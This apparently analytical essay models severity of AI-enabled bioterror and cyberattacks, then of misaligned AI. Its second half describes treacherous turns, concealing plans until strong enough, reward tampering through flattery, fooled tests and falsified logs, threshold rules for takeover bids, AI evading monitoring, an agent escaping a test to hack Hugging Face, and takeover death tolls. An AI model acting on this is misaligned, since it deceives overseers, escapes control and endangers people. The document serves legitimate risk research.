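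Righetti gets the 20% chance of taking off by multiplying a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic, a 50% chance that the attacker picks such a design, and an 80% chance that it then spreads. (The product is 16%, which he rounds up.) The first is about a fact that is the same for all attackers. If no known design would work, every release fails, and if one would, each release has a 40% chance of becoming an epidemic. The outcomes of separate attacks are therefore not independent, because each failed release would be some evidence that the rest will fail too. In the larger survey that Righetti drew on, opinion on whether any known design would work split into two camps, with few people in the middle.

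AI could change that by helping someone discover a new virus. In Righetti's scenario for this, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only a little further, from 1.0% to 1.3%. Expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because the average epidemic kills 10 million people instead of 2.5 million. Laboratory coaching for novices, by contrast, increases the harm by making attacks more frequent.

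### Which attackers succeed

In Righetti's baseline, biology PhDs make up fewer than one in a thousand of the people with the means to attack but account for about three quarters of the risk. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) found a similar pattern in *Who Should We Fear More*, which models an attack as a chain of steps that the attacker must all complete. In their model, a successful attack is most likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weak actors are far more numerous.

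This is because small differences in skill compound with each step. Suppose that an expert has a 90% chance of passing each step and a novice has a 50% chance. Over ten steps, the expert is about 360 times as likely to succeed, so experts would carry out most of the successful attacks even if novices outnumbered them 100 to one. Over three steps, the expert is only about six times as likely to succeed, and with the same numbers of people, novices would carry out about 94% of the successful attacks. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the number of steps falls. AI that removed steps, or made them easy for everyone, would have the same effect, which is why graduates replace PhDs as the main source of risk in Righetti's future with AI.

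This affects severity as well as frequency if experts make deadlier viruses. Righetti uses the same E and D for all three groups, but his reviewers thought a virus's chance of taking off would depend on which group made it. If novices' viruses are less likely to spread, AI could multiply the number of attacks while making the typical attack milder.

### Forecasts and a laboratory trial

In the larger survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. That is twice Righetti's baseline for an event at least ten times as deadly, but the question covered any human cause, not only lone attackers.

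The experts also said how their answer would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. In the influenza scenario, the median fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from getting round safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

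Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' conditional forecast meant that the risk had already risen fivefold. That conclusion depends on whether a model that scores well on a written test can also help someone produce viruses in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025. In it, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models, including o3, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Staff judged the results without knowing who had used AI.

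Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of those without it, and they got further through almost every stage. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

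The trial is good evidence against a huge effect from mid-2025 models, and it shows that o3's test score was not enough to make novices as capable as virologists. It is weaker evidence that the effect falls below Righetti's threshold of ten percentage points, because so few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The upper end of the interval for the core tasks is 2.62 times the internet group's success rate, or about 17%, which would be an increase of slightly more than ten points. Righetti, who was also an author of the trial, would need a larger trial to tell whether the effect reaches the threshold.

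The tasks were also simpler than a real attack, because participants did not have to obtain the materials, equip a laboratory or join the steps into one project. However, 40% of those with AI never showed it a photograph of their work, and more experienced users might have got more help from it. The models are now more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case for newer ones.

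Specialists and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it, overestimating both how many would succeed and how much AI would help. They had earlier underestimated how soon AI would pass the virology test. The models of bioterrorism rely on the same kind of expert judgement for inputs that nobody can test, such as how many people want to start an epidemic.

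### Cyberattacks as a chain of steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateurs redirecting a company's invoices to states sabotaging a large power grid. It calculates the expected loss in dollars per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. Because an attacker has to get through every necessary stage of the attack, the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each stage.

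For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, nine security experts estimated how each factor would change as AI solved harder hacking problems. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues asked an AI model to play five different experts. AI at its late-2025 capability raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. Murray and colleagues call the numbers illustrative and advise against basing decisions on them.

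The two exceptions, ransomware against large companies and espionage by leading states, show how much the average can depend on rare, very large losses. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might hinder attackers this skilled. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which cut off those losses and so lowered the average. Where human and simulated experts assessed the same scenario, the humans expected much larger increases, and their estimates became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI became more capable.

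That heavier tail describes the experts' uncertainty about the average loss per year, not how much damage varies between individual attacks. Murray and colleagues think the damage per attack probably has a heavy tail too, and say it would be better to model it separately. Their current method can't produce a true power law, because it draws damage from a distribution with a fixed maximum.

Some of their results bear on whether AI would make that tail heavier by helping attackers go after bigger victims. In the ransomware models, AI markedly increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but changed the number targeting large ones little, which is evidence against this. For infrastructure, AI drew relatively more attackers to large targets, but successful attacks on them increased less than those on small ones.

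The cyber models and Righetti's have almost the same structure, but they describe different patterns of loss. Many cyberattacks succeed every year, and the damage can be almost any amount, from a few hundred thousand dollars for a redirected invoice to billions for a grid failure. Insurers and police would see AI's effect in the yearly totals. Righetti's model implies about one epidemic every 670 years at baseline and one every 95 years in his future scenario with AI. Even in that scenario, a decade would have about a 90% chance of passing without an epidemic.

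### Tests on simulated networks

Evidence on attackers' chance of success is accumulating faster for cyberattacks than for biological attacks. In March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* reported expert estimates that AI models at the time might raise a criminal group's chance of successfully developing and deploying malware by 5–10%. By December 2026, AI models were breaking into a well-defended simulated company without human help.

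That result comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The institute, part of the British government, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. In April 2026 a model completed its attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, has stronger security and no deliberately planted weakness. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke in on every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reported that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

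A setup error gave the models a head start, and no security staff were monitoring the network. The lack of monitoring matters because models have hardly improved at hiding from defenders. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular scored GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evasion, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

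The institute also switched off the models' safeguards. Murray and colleagues likewise assume that attackers have full access to a model's abilities, and suggest that a later version of their risk model could multiply the risk by the chance of getting that access. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get round its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A determined attacker can try repeatedly, so their chance of getting help may be higher than the remaining 8.5%. If each attempt were independent, at least one of eight would succeed about half the time. Monitoring can make repeated attempts riskier, but not when attackers run the model on their own computers.

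In Murray's terms, the range results are a reason to raise the estimated chance of success, but they don't show how much damage each success would do. An attacker who can enter one network for $50 can afford to try thousands, but a single very large loss still requires an important target or a weakness that many targets share.

### What a first attack could reveal

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments might contribute to a major cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may happen. Such predictions are a practical way to test step-by-step models, because a single attack can reveal a lot about who the attackers were and how they got help from AI. Checking an estimate of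 a 1% yearly chance, by comparison, would take centuries.

Righetti's model makes a similar prediction possible. In the model, science or engineering graduates without a biology PhD cause about 19% of lone-attacker epidemics at baseline and 60% in the future with AI. If such a graduate caused the first lone-attacker epidemic, that alone would roughly triple the odds of the future estimates being right relative to the baseline ones. But the epidemic's death toll would be only one draw from a distribution that runs from 10,000 deaths to more than 100 million.

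## Why a misaligned AI might cause little harm or total harm

Righetti's model has a gap between failed attacks and epidemics because a virus either spreads or dies out. Misalignment might have a similar gap because a capable AI system could weigh its chances before doing anything harmful. A system that expects people to stop it and retrain it has a reason to behave well, but it loses that reason once it expects that they can't. Failures of intermediate size would then be rare, because the system would gain little from them and lose its freedom.

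### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of this argument is in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from the philosopher's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom imagines years in which driverless trucks crash and military drones shoot civilians by mistake, but accidents become rarer as the systems improve. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a far more capable system in a closed environment, find that it becomes more cooperative as they make it more intelligent, and release it, with disastrous results. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes "without warning or provocation" when it is strong enough.

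In this scenario, the accident record gives almost no evidence about the disaster. The accidents come from poor judgement, which improves as the system becomes more intelligent, but greater intelligence also makes the aims that lead to the disaster more dangerous.

The AI need not have planned the turn long in advance. Bostrom describes an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. For years, the best way to do that is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes capable enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. If it is still too weak to get away with this, it hides the idea until it is stronger.

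Alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (2023) that ordinary training could have a similar effect. A system that developers train by rewarding results they like can earn a high reward by corrupting the measurement. It might flatter the person who grades it, write code that fools the tests, falsify logs or tamper with a server to hide its errors. In the most extreme case, AI systems disempower humanity, after which nobody can lower their reward. If people would eventually notice and penalize anything short of that, a system seeking high reward would have reason to avoid the lesser tricks.

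Punishing those mistakes could teach a system not to misbehave, or to misbehave only when nobody can correct it. Both lessons fit the training data, and Christiano doesn't know which one a system would learn. If it learns the second, each correction removes small failures but leaves the large one in place. He would be surprised to see AI take over a single country before it took over the world. He expects the warnings to be more like an AI system disabling the server it runs on, which is harder to connect with a catastrophe.

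*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives another reason why there may be few failures between little harm and total harm. The awareness that lets a system recognize the benefits of power may be much the same as the awareness that lets it recognize the consequences of getting caught. If a system acquires both at about the same time, the period of clumsy, visible attempts to gain power could be very short or might not happen, even if AI improves gradually.

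### When acting beats waiting

The argument can be written as a decision rule. A system makes a bid for power if

pW + (1 − p)L > S

where p is its chance of success and W, L and S are the values it places on winning, losing and waiting. Rearranging gives the chance of success at which it starts to act:

p* = (S − L) / (W − L)

Suppose winning is worth 100 to the system and losing is worth 0. If waiting is worth 90, the system acts when its chance of success reaches 90%, but if waiting is worth only 20, it acts at 20%.

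Suppose that a system's chance of taking over rises slowly and that it makes a bid as soon as that chance reaches its threshold for acting. The threshold is then also the probability that a bid escalates to a takeover. If the threshold is 0.9, only 10% of bids fail, so outcomes between little harm and total harm are very rare. If it is 0.2, 80% of bids fail, and some of those could do a great deal of damage before failing.

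Waiting is valuable to a misaligned AI mostly because it might win later. If success is worth 100, a system that expects a 95% chance of success next year, and a 95% chance of still operating with the same aims, should value waiting at 0.95 × 0.95 × 100, or about 90. A system that expects its developers to replace it next month has much less to gain from waiting.

Losing may also be less bad for an AI than it seems. Bostrom considers an AI that doesn't mind being shut down because it expects its developers to give its successor similar aims. If losing is worth 80 to such a system and waiting is worth 90, the chance of success it needs before acting falls from 0.9 to 0.5, and a bid made at that threshold would fail half the time. A treacherous turn could also include a modest, visible failure. Bostrom suggests that an AI might malfunction on purpose so that the engineers who investigate draw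 a false lesson and trust the next system more.

The rule depends on the system's own estimate of p, which may be wrong. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, also by Carlsmith, assumes that the estimate is at least decently calibrated. If systems put their chance of success at 0.9 when it is really 0.5, half of their bids would fail. Systems that overestimate their chances act sooner than systems that underestimate them, so the earliest bids would come disproportionately from overconfident systems.

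Such a bid could still be very destructive. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, worries about an AI that acts too early and kills "merely" hundreds of millions of people. He proposes the term "major strategic advantage" for enough power to threaten human society with catastrophe. He adds that an AI that turns on its creators might only want more autonomy and a defence against stronger AIs, not control of the world. Its threshold would then depend on its goals and on what the other systems could do.

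The size of a system's aims also matters because a system with small aims can achieve them without a takeover. Christiano expects systems that would be satisfied with controlling their own computer for 30 seconds, for example, to cause local failures. Large harm is more likely from a system whose aims always benefit from more resources. Many researchers think most aims are like this, because power helps with almost anything. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalises that claim and finds some truth in it, but concludes that it may not predict much, since an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give it.

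Carl Shulman (2010) compared the same three values more than a decade earlier in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*: what an AI expects from cooperation, from successful aggression, and from failed aggression. He concludes that AIs that might defeat humanity, but can't be confident of it, are less dangerous than the analysis of very powerful AIs suggests. A lower chance of success also weakens the motive to fight. He proposes building systems whose demands people can easily satisfy, and making credible promises that narrow the gap between what an AI gets from cooperating and what it would get from winning.

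Shulman's proposals raise S in the rule. If cooperation already gives a system 99 of a possible 100, it won't act until it is 99% sure of winning. Far fewer bids would happen, but nearly all of them would succeed. The proposals could thus make the world safer overall, even though the remaining bids would do more harm on average.

### Two stable outcomes

The route to catastrophe that Christiano considers most likely involves many AI systems, in a world where AI runs factories, trades shares, writes most code and does most of the monitoring of other AI. One misbehaving system is not a great danger there, because the others will stop it or report it. But if most of them would prefer a takeover, each one's chance of success depends on whether the rest join in, as in a coup. A system that rebels alone while people are in control will fail, but once enough systems have rebelled, others can join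 them safely. Christiano thinks a shock such as a war could tip the world from human control to AI takeover, and that human control becomes less stable as a joint takeover gets easier. He considers outcomes like this plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent.

Two stable outcomes can also arise when no system plans a takeover. In an invented example, three randomly chosen AI systems review each new one, and the new system turns out uncooperative, meaning resistant to human oversight, if at least two of its reviewers are uncooperative. If a share u of the current systems is uncooperative, the share in the next generation is

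3u² − 2u³

Within five generations, the share falls below 3% if it starts at 40% and rises above 97% if it starts at 60%. This would also happen if the reviewers were only careless, as long as they passed on their carelessness.

If accidents in training also make 10% of the otherwise cooperative systems uncooperative, the share of uncooperative systems settles at about 17% when it starts below a third and goes to 100% when it starts above a third. If accidents affect more than one in nine, the share goes to 100% from any starting point. A rise in the accident rate from 11% to 12% would therefore eventually take the share from about a quarter to 100%.

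In 2026 the research group EleutherAI published a far more detailed model of this race between AI capability and oversight. It begins with a similar argument, that people need AI's help to supervise AI, so if they fall behind they also lose the means of catching up. The model divides the AI labour that goes into building new AI into two kinds. Cooperative labour makes later systems easier to oversee and correct. Uncooperative labour makes them harder to oversee and passes on the same tendency. The uncooperative share, u, changes according to

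du/dσ = γ(F_u/F − u)

Here σ is the logarithm of how much AI labour has grown, so the model measures progress by growth and not by the calendar. F_u/F is the uncooperative share of newly produced labour, and γ is the speed at which new labour replaces old. The amount of new uncooperative labour is

F_u = (1 − O)(leakage + ku)

where O is the proportion of misbehaviour that developers have learned to detect and fix, leakage is the uncooperative labour that people and cooperative AI produce by accident, and k is how well uncooperative labour reproduces its traits compared with cooperative labour. The feedback comes through O. Uncooperative labour develops ways to evade monitoring, which lowers O and lets more uncooperative labour through.

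EleutherAI's central estimates are that 5% of AI labour is uncooperative today, about 6% of cooperative work leaks, k is 1, and monitoring catches half of all misbehaviour. With these estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25% whatever its starting value, so the model has one stable outcome, well short of total loss. The feedback is too weak to produce a tipping point because evasion takes time to develop and only adds to a difficulty that is growing anyway as AI systems become more complex.

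The result is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the leakage from AI labour or tripling the effort on monitoring keeps the share below 10%, while slightly more pessimistic estimates lead to full takeover. When EleutherAI drew the uncertain inputs at random, 35% of runs stayed below 10%. Of the other runs, 12% settled between 10% and 20%, and most passed 20%. Outcomes in these runs depended much more on how hard oversight turned out to be than on which side of a tipping point the world started on.

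The model still doesn't rule out two stable outcomes, because EleutherAI regards it as valid only while uncooperative labour is a small minority. It leaves out attacks by uncooperative systems on cooperative ones, which would push a high uncooperative share towards 100%. It also leaves out people moving resources from expanding AI to controlling it, which would reduce that share. The model holds leakage constant, so the share changes smoothly. When EleutherAI made leakage jump to 90% to imitate the scenario *AI 2027*, the uncooperative share rose from about 25% to nearly 100%.

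The central result may also be too pessimistic because the model assumes that all observed misbehaviour passes to later systems, while most of it doesn't today. If only a tenth does, the uncooperative share of AI labour, u, ends up at about 1.5%. Either way, u measures how much labour is uncooperative, not how much harm it does. If a quarter of AI labour were uncooperative, it could ruin some research projects or sabotage a power grid.

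### What a threshold implies about harm

The sudden change in the invented example, when accidents pass one in nine, is a simple case of catastrophe theory, the mathematics of how a gradual change in conditions can make a stable state disappear, so that the system jumps to another one. Perrier applies the theory to AI. In the simplest version, harm is zero while some control parameter stays below a threshold, and above it the harm depends on how far the new state is from the old one. Perrier doesn't specify what the parameter would be in practice. Candidates include computing power, degree of agency and the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards.

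Perrier's main theorem assumes that the new state is infinitely far away at the moment of crossing. This assumption alone makes every crossing cause unlimited harm and the harm profile perfectly bimodal. In the paper's worked example, the new state instead starts at zero and moves away in proportion to the square root of the distance past the threshold. A system slightly past the threshold would therefore do slight harm, and if harm is proportional to the size of the new state, a system would have to be four times as far past the threshold to do twice the harm.

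Perrier describes the overall result as a concentration of probability at zero harm plus a heavy tail, which is closer to the usual picture of misuse than to two clusters at little harm and total harm. A threshold in the cause produces a gap between low and high levels of harm only if the next stable state is far away, as in the example of the three reviewers, where the share has no stable value between a quarter and 100%.

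### Carlsmith's six premises

In a report, Carlsmith estimates the probability that a very large failure would become a total one. The report concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. Carlsmith gave each premise in the argument a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

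| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
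| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He had always called the numbers unstable. Using low and high values in the original calculation gave results from about 1% to about 40%.

The first four premises together have a probability of 13.5%, and adding the fifth reduces that to 5.4%. The difference, about 8%, is the probability that AI systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage but don't disempower humanity. These futures make up 60% of those in which power-seeking AI does that much damage, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a misaligned AI would cause either little harm or total harm.

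Carlsmith expects this mostly because of how people would respond. He thinks it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that people will contain the damage. Each serious incident could lead to product recalls, new laws or international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to build fewer reactors. He also points out that a trillion dollars in damage is far from total loss. It is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and he cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States alone $16 trillion.

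Even so, 40% is a high probability for such a large step. Stix and colleagues valued their most costly loss-of-control scenario at $550 trillion. Under a power law with alpha 0.5, only about 4% of events that reach $1 trillion would reach $550 trillion. Carlsmith's estimate therefore implies a high probability of the most severe outcomes, as well as a substantial probability of outcomes in the middle of the range.

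It is uncertain how often the harm would fall between little and total, because the trillion dollars is the combined damage from all the systems. Thousands of small thefts and break-ins could add up to that amount without any single event of intermediate size. The estimate also doesn't include a breakdown of where the other 60% of cases would stop between $1 trillion and total loss. If nearly all of those cases ended below $20 trillion, there would still be a wide gap between them and total loss.

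It is also unclear whether Carlsmith would still say 40%, because the note announcing his revision gives only the new total. If the whole increase came from the fifth premise, its probability would have to rise to at least 78%, meaning that most trillion-dollar failures would end in disempowerment. If the increase came from the earlier premises, the 40% would be unchanged.

Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and a 3% chance that it would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Dividing the second figure by the first implies about a 25% chance that the lesser catastrophe would escalate to near-extinction. For superforecasters, the medians were 2.13% and 0.38%, which implies about 18%. Both results are below Carlsmith's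 40%, although they start from a far worse disaster than a trillion dollars of damage. The comparison is rough because the forecasts covered any catastrophe that AI causes, including through misuse, and because a takeover that left millions of people alive would count towards Carlsmith's 40% but not towards the forecasters' chance of near-extinction.

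## How takeover attempts could fail or stop partway

By Carlsmith's estimates, most power-seeking AI failures that cause trillion-dollar damage would stop short of permanently disempowering humanity. In these cases, AI systems would either try to take power and fail, or seek less than full control. An attempt that fails, or that wins only limited or temporary control, is a partial takeover attempt. The harm from such attempts would fall between that of minor misalignment failures and that of permanent disempowerment, and early attempts might alert people to the danger.

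### Why a system might act too soon

A patient system with good judgement would wait to attempt a takeover until it was likely to succeed, but many systems may lack the patience or the judgement. A system that its developers are about to replace has less reason to wait, so it might seize a laboratory's computers even with little chance of keeping them. It would have less motive to do so if it thought it could pass its aims on to the next model, which would be safer.

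A model's skills are also uneven. It could be very good at breaking into computers but poor at predicting how a government would respond. It might understand its own situation so poorly that it launches an attack without realising that people can stop it by unplugging the machine it runs on, or destroys that machine itself.

Systems with limited aims, such as theft or sabotage, would stop once they had achieved them. A system that pursues a high reward signal might break through whatever protects the signal, set it to the maximum and then do nothing more. But systems with limited aims could still cause severe harm. A system whose goals cover only the next hour would have no reason to follow a ten-year plan, but it could do something terrible within that hour.

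Overconfident systems would tend to attack first, and the more systems there are, the more reckless the first attacker is likely to be. An online essay illustrates this with a simulation of 1,000 AI systems secretly plotting against humanity. Each needs ten years of preparation for a good chance of winning but has to estimate that time for itself. The estimates average ten years, with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack typically comes after about four years, or after about seven and a half if there are only ten systems. Even with three systems, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one underestimates the time it needs and attacks too early.

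The simulation assumes that the systems make independent errors and are as likely to underestimate how long they need as to overestimate it. Copies of one model would probably err in the same direction. If they all overestimated, the first attack would come late and might well succeed.

### Ten attempts with a 5% chance each

Suppose ten AI systems attempt a takeover one after another, each with an independent 5% chance of success. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%, which leaves about a 40% chance that at least one succeeds. In about 88% of the cases where one succeeds, at least one failed attempt comes first. People would probably see a failed attempt before a successful one, but they would still be in great danger.

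The danger that remains after a failed takeover attempt depends on how people respond. If the first failure leads to security measures that cut every later system's chance of taking over to 1%, the overall chance of a takeover falls from 40% to about 13%.

The example also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose instead that all ten systems face the same defence, which has a 95% chance of stopping them all and a 5% chance of stopping none. Then either the first attempt succeeds or all ten fail. The chance of a takeover is only 5%, but no failed attempt would precede it.

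### Kokotajlo and Shah on whether failures would come first

In the days of GPT-3, the AI safety researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued online with Rohin Shah about warning shots, which are visible, limited failures that show a larger danger before it arrives. Shah thought people should expect them. He reasoned that humans deceive one another all the time, and are known to do so, without being able to take over the world. An AI might likewise trick a chief executive into handing over a company's money. If nothing like that happened before a takeover, Shah thought the most likely explanation would be a sudden jump in what AI systems could do together.

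Kokotajlo replied that no jump was necessary. He distinguished three abilities that could all improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would work. But if systems become good at deception and at judging their chances before they can take over, none will try until it is ready, and the first attempt will succeed. He compared them to a mutinous crew who keep quiet until they are strong enough to seize the ship.

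Shah accepted the comparison for attempts to take over the world, but not for lesser harms. He gave these probabilities of at least one failure of each kind.

| Kind of failure | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its owner would object | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
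| Major damage | An AI blows up a building and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| Failed takeover of the world | An AI tries to release a pandemic that would kill everyone, but fails | 20% |

The numbers decline steadily, as they might for misuse, but they are not a severity profile. For each one, Shah assumed that AI systems able to do that much damage are already doing a lot of the world's work, that nobody has solved the problem in practice, and that AI abilities haven't jumped. He also left out takeover attempts that other AI systems defeat, because he thought people would already have lost meaningful control by then.

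By the end, the two disagreed more about the effect of failures than about which ones would happen. Kokotajlo expected small failures to make institutions only moderately more careful, and a failed takeover to make them much more careful. Elsewhere he gave about a 5% chance to an AI with little to gain from waiting gambling on a takeover, getting partway and failing. He thought few systems would be capable enough to frighten people but not to win. That is easier to believe if frightening people requires seizing a country. Killing many people requires much less ability, so a wider range of systems should be able to do that and still fail at a takeover.

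### The sordid stumble

Kokotajlo's argument, like Bostrom's treacherous turn, requires AI to become good at deception early. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel doubts that it will. He thinks an AI of middling intelligence would struggle to keep its lies consistent around people who were still smarter than it. He also thinks it would probably do something objectionable before it had learned that people objected or how to hide what it had done.

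Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, call this the "sordid stumble". They add that the result also depends on people, since an AI that lies clumsily can still succeed if nobody is looking closely.

Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, saw no reason to think a treacherous turn especially likely and suggested looking for the conditions that produce one in AI systems less intelligent than people. A sordid stumble reveals an AI's bad values but need not involve a bid for power, and it might do no damage. Goertzel could therefore be right even if misalignment causes no medium-sized disasters. In that case, people would find the problem while it was still small.

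Limited failures have already happened. The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test, went unnoticed on the internet for days and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Whether failures like this make a later disaster less likely depends on what people learn from them.

### Whether people would learn from a warning

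A 2026 post on preparing for warning shots argues that warning shots have become more plausible than early writers on AI risk assumed, because developers keep replacing models, the models' abilities are uneven, and progress may be slow enough for partial failures. The post doesn't call them likely, and its main concern is that a warning could be ambiguous and that governments might respond badly or not at all. It recommends deciding in advance how to respond to particular kinds of failure, before panic and commercial incentives interfere. It also cautions against manufacturing warning shots. One reader doubted that anything short of many deaths or great economic damage would move the public.

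Some failures may stay hidden. Theft by a misaligned system can look like ordinary theft, and a company whose system misbehaves has reasons to keep quiet. People may also misread the failures they do see. If the first systems to attack are the worst at judging their own strength, they may also be very bad at attacking, and the public could conclude that rogue AI is no threat. According to the essay on reckless systems, a series of increasingly capable attacks would end this false comfort.

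In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano warns that if developers are good at stopping small failures early, there may be no medium-sized warnings. Ordinary safety work could therefore reduce the total number of failures while making those that remain more likely to be either small or very large.

A clear warning might also come too late. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI went conspicuously rogue and the players agreed to shut it down worldwide, which took them a few months. By then a highly capable AI was hiding on a few computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. The result reflects the players' assumptions, so it illustrates the possibility but is weak evidence of how likely it is.

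Catching one misaligned system could lead to more attacks, because others may expect a crackdown and act before they are ready. Many of these attempts would fail, but together they could do far more damage than the first one.

### How much damage a partial failure could do

At the lower end, partial failures would look like serious crimes or industrial accidents. In a fictional scenario from the essay on reckless systems, an AI meant to build a car factory starts a secret biological laboratory in the basement and kills several people to cover it up. A few years later, an AI meant to make perfume releases a virus that kills several thousand people, a death toll similar to that of the September 11 attacks.

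The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* grades loss-of-control events by how widespread they are and whether people can still correct them. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, evidence that systems are hiding their strategy, and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and the harm is large. The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, which would give people a chance to notice level 4 events before level 5 events occur.

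A failed takeover attempt could also kill as many people as a world war. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research says that failed attempts might kill many people, especially if there are many rogue systems, because it is then more likely that at least one would benefit from a pandemic or some other mass killing. A war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would now kill about 300 million people. One low-confidence guess is that around 1 billion people would die, with a lognormal spread, if AI systems start a war with weapons of mass destruction, slaughter people in countries they control, or wreck the environment while competing with one another. Some of those cases would be partial takeovers and others complete ones.

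### Deaths after a successful takeover

Greenblatt's overall figures for a successful takeover, a 25% chance of extinction and about half of all people dead in expectation, combine several causes.

The largest of these risks is industrial expansion. AI systems that covered the planet with factories, or boiled the oceans with waste heat, would kill everyone unless they had some reason not to. But sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a very weak motive could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AIs would have such a motive, either because they cared slightly about people or because someone else would reward them for sparing them. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a weak motive would not be enough, for instance because competing AIs could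 not accept even a short delay. After allowing for stronger motives, he estimates a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

If expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt still expects the takeover itself to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Weaker AIs would probably kill more, because they would find it harder to secure control with so many potential opponents alive. He also sees a small chance that AIs would actively want people dead.

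Levin expects far fewer intermediate outcomes. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight, and they would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Armies, hospitals and power grids keep deaths down until they fail, after which deaths can rise very quickly. An AI able to kill half of humanity would probably soon be able to kill everyone many times over, so it would stop at half only if its abilities and intentions fell in a narrow range.

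These arguments are strongest for an AI that is indifferent or hostile to people. An AI that wanted some people alive could stop at any point, however much power it had. Levin replies that only a narrow range of preferences would be strong enough to make an AI keep people alive but too weak to make it avoid killing billions by accident. He also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh downsides so rationally, since current models often defy people after lapsing into a confused or malicious persona.

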